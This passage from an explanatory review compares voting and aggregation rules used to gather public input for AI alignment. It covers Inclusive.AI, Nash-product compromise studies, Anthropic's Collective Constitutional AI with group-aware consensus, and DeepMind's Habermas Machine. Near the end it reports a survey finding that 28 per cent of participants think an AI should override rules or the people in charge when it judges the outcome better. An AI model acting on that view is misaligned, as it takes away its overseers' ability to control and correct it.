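| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 | Track preferences |
| Blind US users, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 | Tags |
| Blind US users, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 | Tags |
| Blind US users, weighted, equal | 18 | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 | Tags |
| Blind US users, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 | Track preferences |

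Accounts of the project give different numbers of participants. The project page, University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235. The project report, *Inclusive.AI* by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, gives 183, and the journal paper gives 177. The report and the paper both count 102 people in the first round, but the report counts 81 in the second and the paper counts 75. Adding the 56 pilot participants would bring these totals to 239 and 233, neither of which matches the project page. None of the three accounts explains the differences. The paper repeats the report's demographic percentages and satisfaction scores unchanged, so those figures may include people who are missing from the paper's voting data.

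### Whether the rule changed the winner

The project report concludes that different voting arrangements led to different winning options. The published averages only weakly support this. In the first round, the same option had the highest share in all four groups. In the second, one of the four groups had a different leading option. With equal tokens, the two voting methods produced the same leading option in each round.

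The option with the highest average share may not be the official winner either. Suppose ten people each put 100 tokens on X, while 15 people each put 50 on Y and spread the rest across other options. X leads by 1,000 tokens to 750, but Y wins under quadratic voting, by about 106 votes to 100. When people hold unequal numbers of tokens, the average can differ even more from the vote count. In a group of 18, about four people would hold 80 per cent of the tokens and could decide a weighted vote by themselves, but the table gives all 18 equal weight.

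That equal weighting also means the extra tokens can't directly explain why support for tags fell from 41 to 22 per cent among blind users with weighted voting. Either unequal tokens changed how people voted, or the two groups already held different opinions. The groups are small enough for chance to matter. Among blind users with quadratic voting and unequal tokens, for example, tags led by only 2.3 percentage points, while individual shares typically differed from the average by about 20 points.

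Sharma and colleagues tested whether the voting method was related to how people divided their tokens. In the first round it was (p = 0.02; a difference this large would appear about 2 per cent of the time if the method made no difference). Quadratic voters put a share of their tokens about 11 percentage points smaller on using additional user information. In the second round they found no clear relation (p = 0.38). How tokens were distributed among voters had no clear effect in either round, except for a borderline result among blind users in one version of the analysis (p = 0.08), which Sharma and colleagues treat as significant.

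Some evidence therefore suggests that the voting method affects how people fill in their ballots. Applying both methods to the same ballots would show whether the way votes are counted also changes the result. The researchers have posted their data, but the paper reports no such recount.

### Whether people liked the rule

The evidence about people's reactions is stronger, though mixed. On five-point scales, participants overall rated their voting method 4.14 as a meaningful way to include their voice. Those who used quadratic voting rated their method about 0.4 points fairer than those who used weighted voting rated theirs. They also rated political equality somewhat higher, but participatory democracy and civil liberties about 0.2 points lower.

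Equal tokens made a larger difference. People with equal tokens agreed about one point less that the distribution of voting power could lead to unexpected outcomes. Quadratic voting with equal tokens scored 4.53 for electoral democracy, 4.10 for deliberative democracy and 3.97 for political equality.

These results call for caution. The survey had 23 measures of this kind, so each comparison would produce about one result below p = 0.05 by chance. The paper reports some effects with negative coefficients as improvements without explaining how the answers were coded. Ten of the measures came from Varieties of Democracy, a project that rates countries, and it is unclear how participants voting on an image generator understood terms such as "judicial constraints on the executive". Each participant used only one of the two methods, so none could say which they preferred.

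The paper also claims that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. But no group in the experiment used one person, one vote, and every participant belonged to an underserved population. Testing the claim would require a minority and a majority in the same electorate.

Participants enjoyed the process and rated it 6.23 out of 7. Some doubted that developers would act on the result, and the paper reports no change to DALL-E resulting from the votes.

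### A second vote, on political video

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with 114 people in the United States. They showed participants GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. After discussing it, participants voted on whether a model should provide more specific facts, analyse the speakers' emotions, add a way for users to give feedback, or stay as it was.

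| Method and tokens | Number | More facts | Emotions | Feedback | Keep model | Average rating of the process (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% | 3.93 |

All four groups put the options in the same order by average share, although the abstract says that voting methods significantly influence outcomes. The paper's clearest effects are on people's perceptions, and even these depend on the question asked. Quadratic voting with equal tokens had the lowest average rating for the process but did best in an analysis of trust and worries about unexpected outcomes.

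Who voted may have mattered more than which voting rule was used. The researchers also interviewed ten journalists, who criticised GPT-4's summary for leaving out the tone, conflict and drama of the debate. The public discussed emotions too, but gave more votes to facts. Republicans seemed less keen than Democrats on adding facts and keener on a feedback system, although neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08 and 0.05).

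### Which compromise people think is fair

People can also judge the result of a rule instead of the procedure. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups of equal size. The proposals might, for instance, cut the cost of a medical visit by different amounts for each group. If u_a(c) is what group a gets from proposal c and b_a is the group's size, the study compared two ways of choosing:

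- The utilitarian sum picks the proposal with the highest Σ_a b_a · u_a(c).
- The Nash product picks the proposal with the highest Π_a u_a(c)^(b_a).

Suppose one proposal saves two groups $101 each and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so an extra dollar counts for less when it goes to a group that already gets a lot. Raising a group's savings from $1 to $51 adds 3.9 to the sum of natural logarithms, while raising them from $51 to $101 adds only 0.7.

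The researchers generated scenarios systematically instead of picking a few striking cases. They drew charts of the proposals to help people compare the numbers. They tested four versions of the survey with 102 participants each. Where the two methods disagreed, people strongly preferred the result of the product method.

One of the two sets of scenarios can't show exactly why, because its outcomes could only be 1, 51 or 101. With three equal groups, the sum and the product then clearly disagree only about pairs like the one above, where a person who wants equality, or who wants to help the worst-off group, also picks 51 for everyone. The other set avoids this limitation by drawing outcomes from the whole range between 1 and 101. The two methods disagreed in about 17 per cent of those scenarios, compared with 0.8 per cent of the first set.

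The finding matters for the choice of voting rule because the efficiency proofs for quadratic voting and the proofs about distortion use the sum as their standard. A rule could do well by that standard and still produce compromises that most people think unfair. However, using the product requires a meaningful zero point. If both proposals saved every group another $100, the first proposal would have the higher product instead, about 4.1 million against 3.4 million, although the differences between the groups would be the same. Ratings of chatbot responses have no obvious zero, so a developer would have to choose one.

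Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models and found important differences between the models' judgements and people's. Developers who use a language model to predict which compromise a group would accept may therefore get wrong predictions.

### Public input that developers collected

AI companies have consulted the public in several larger exercises. The exercises used different aggregation methods, and none bound the company to follow the result.

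In June 2023, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked people what OpenAI should prioritise in making AI safe. Participants compared pairs of statements on a platform called All Our Ideas and could add their own, according to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The platform normally scores a statement by its estimated average win rate against the others, which is a Borda score, although the exercise wasn't presented as a Borda count. Near-duplicate statements from participants could have affected the ranking, as near-duplicate responses do in reward training. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", which meant it agreed to listen but kept the final decision.

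Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further with Collective Constitutional AI later that year. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online discussion tool. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. It then scores each statement by group-aware consensus:

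GAC(s) = Π_g (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2)

Here N_g is the number of people in group g who voted on the statement, and A_g is the number who agreed with it. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme scores when only a few people have voted.

This rule multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, much as the Nash product multiplies their gains. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other has 300. In the larger group, 95 per cent support statement X, compared with 40 per cent in the smaller, while 75 per cent of each group support statement Y. X has more supporters (785 to 750), but Y has the higher consensus score (about 0.56 to 0.38). Both groups influence the score equally, whatever their size.

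The rule therefore protects a minority by excluding principles the minority rejects, whereas STV would let the minority choose some principles of its own. Anthropic left out statements that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups didn't agree on them. A proportional rule might have included both and left the model to handle the conflict. Requiring consensus gives a more coherent list, but one with little guidance on the subjects that divide people most.

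Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on a constitution its own staff had written. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic's staff still shaped the result, because they filtered the public's statements, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for training. This was a research model, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about accessibility for people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution.

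Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, looks for a statement that a small group can endorse. Each person writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses the Schulze method to choose a winner from the predicted rankings. The participants then criticise the winning draft, and the system repeats the process with their comments.

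More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together after the discussions. The topics were public policies rather than AI behaviour, and nobody trained a chatbot on the statements. The design also combines predicted ballots with a majority rule, which Kahng and colleagues found vulnerable to prediction errors. The risk may be greatest when drafts differ only slightly, though participants can correct some errors when they criticise the winning draft.

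OpenAI has moved from funding outside experiments to consulting people directly. It gave grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, and afterwards said it was designing a process to collect outside input and use it to train its models. One lesson it drew from the grants was that public views changed often, so a single vote may soon be out of date.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible responses to contested prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI drew up possible changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. The rankings helped determine which changes OpenAI considered, but no voting rule decided which ones it adopted.

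Other consultations report percentages without combining them into a decision. In the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys, 28 per cent of participants thought an AI should override existing rules or the people in charge when it works out that this would lead to a better result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that Meta and the AI company Cohere were among the partners that used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. Because the surveys give only percentages, the companies are free to decide how large a minority has to be before they take account of it.

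### Training on the same ballots under different rules

No published experiment appears to have taken one set of human votes on moral questions, combined them under different voting rules, and trained language models on the results. Inclusive.AI varied the voting rule but didn't train a model. Collective Constitutional AI trained two models, but different people wrote their constitutions, so comparing the models can't isolate the effect of the voting rule. In the closest experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model by two methods on simulated votes about colours.

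A direct trial of the voting rules would need a panel to rank several responses to each of many prompts. The researchers could merge the rankings separately by the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs, train a copy of the same model on each set of results, and ask new participants to compare the models' answers without knowing which rule produced them. Anthropic's data would allow a similar trial with principles, because the same votes could produce one constitution by total support and another by group-aware consensus.

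The differences might be hard to detect. If the rules chose different responses on 500 of 10,000 prompts, people comparing the models on randomly chosen prompts would mostly see similar answers. The researchers would have to concentrate on new prompts that resemble the 500. They would also need to train several models under each rule, since two training runs on identical data can produce models that answer differently.
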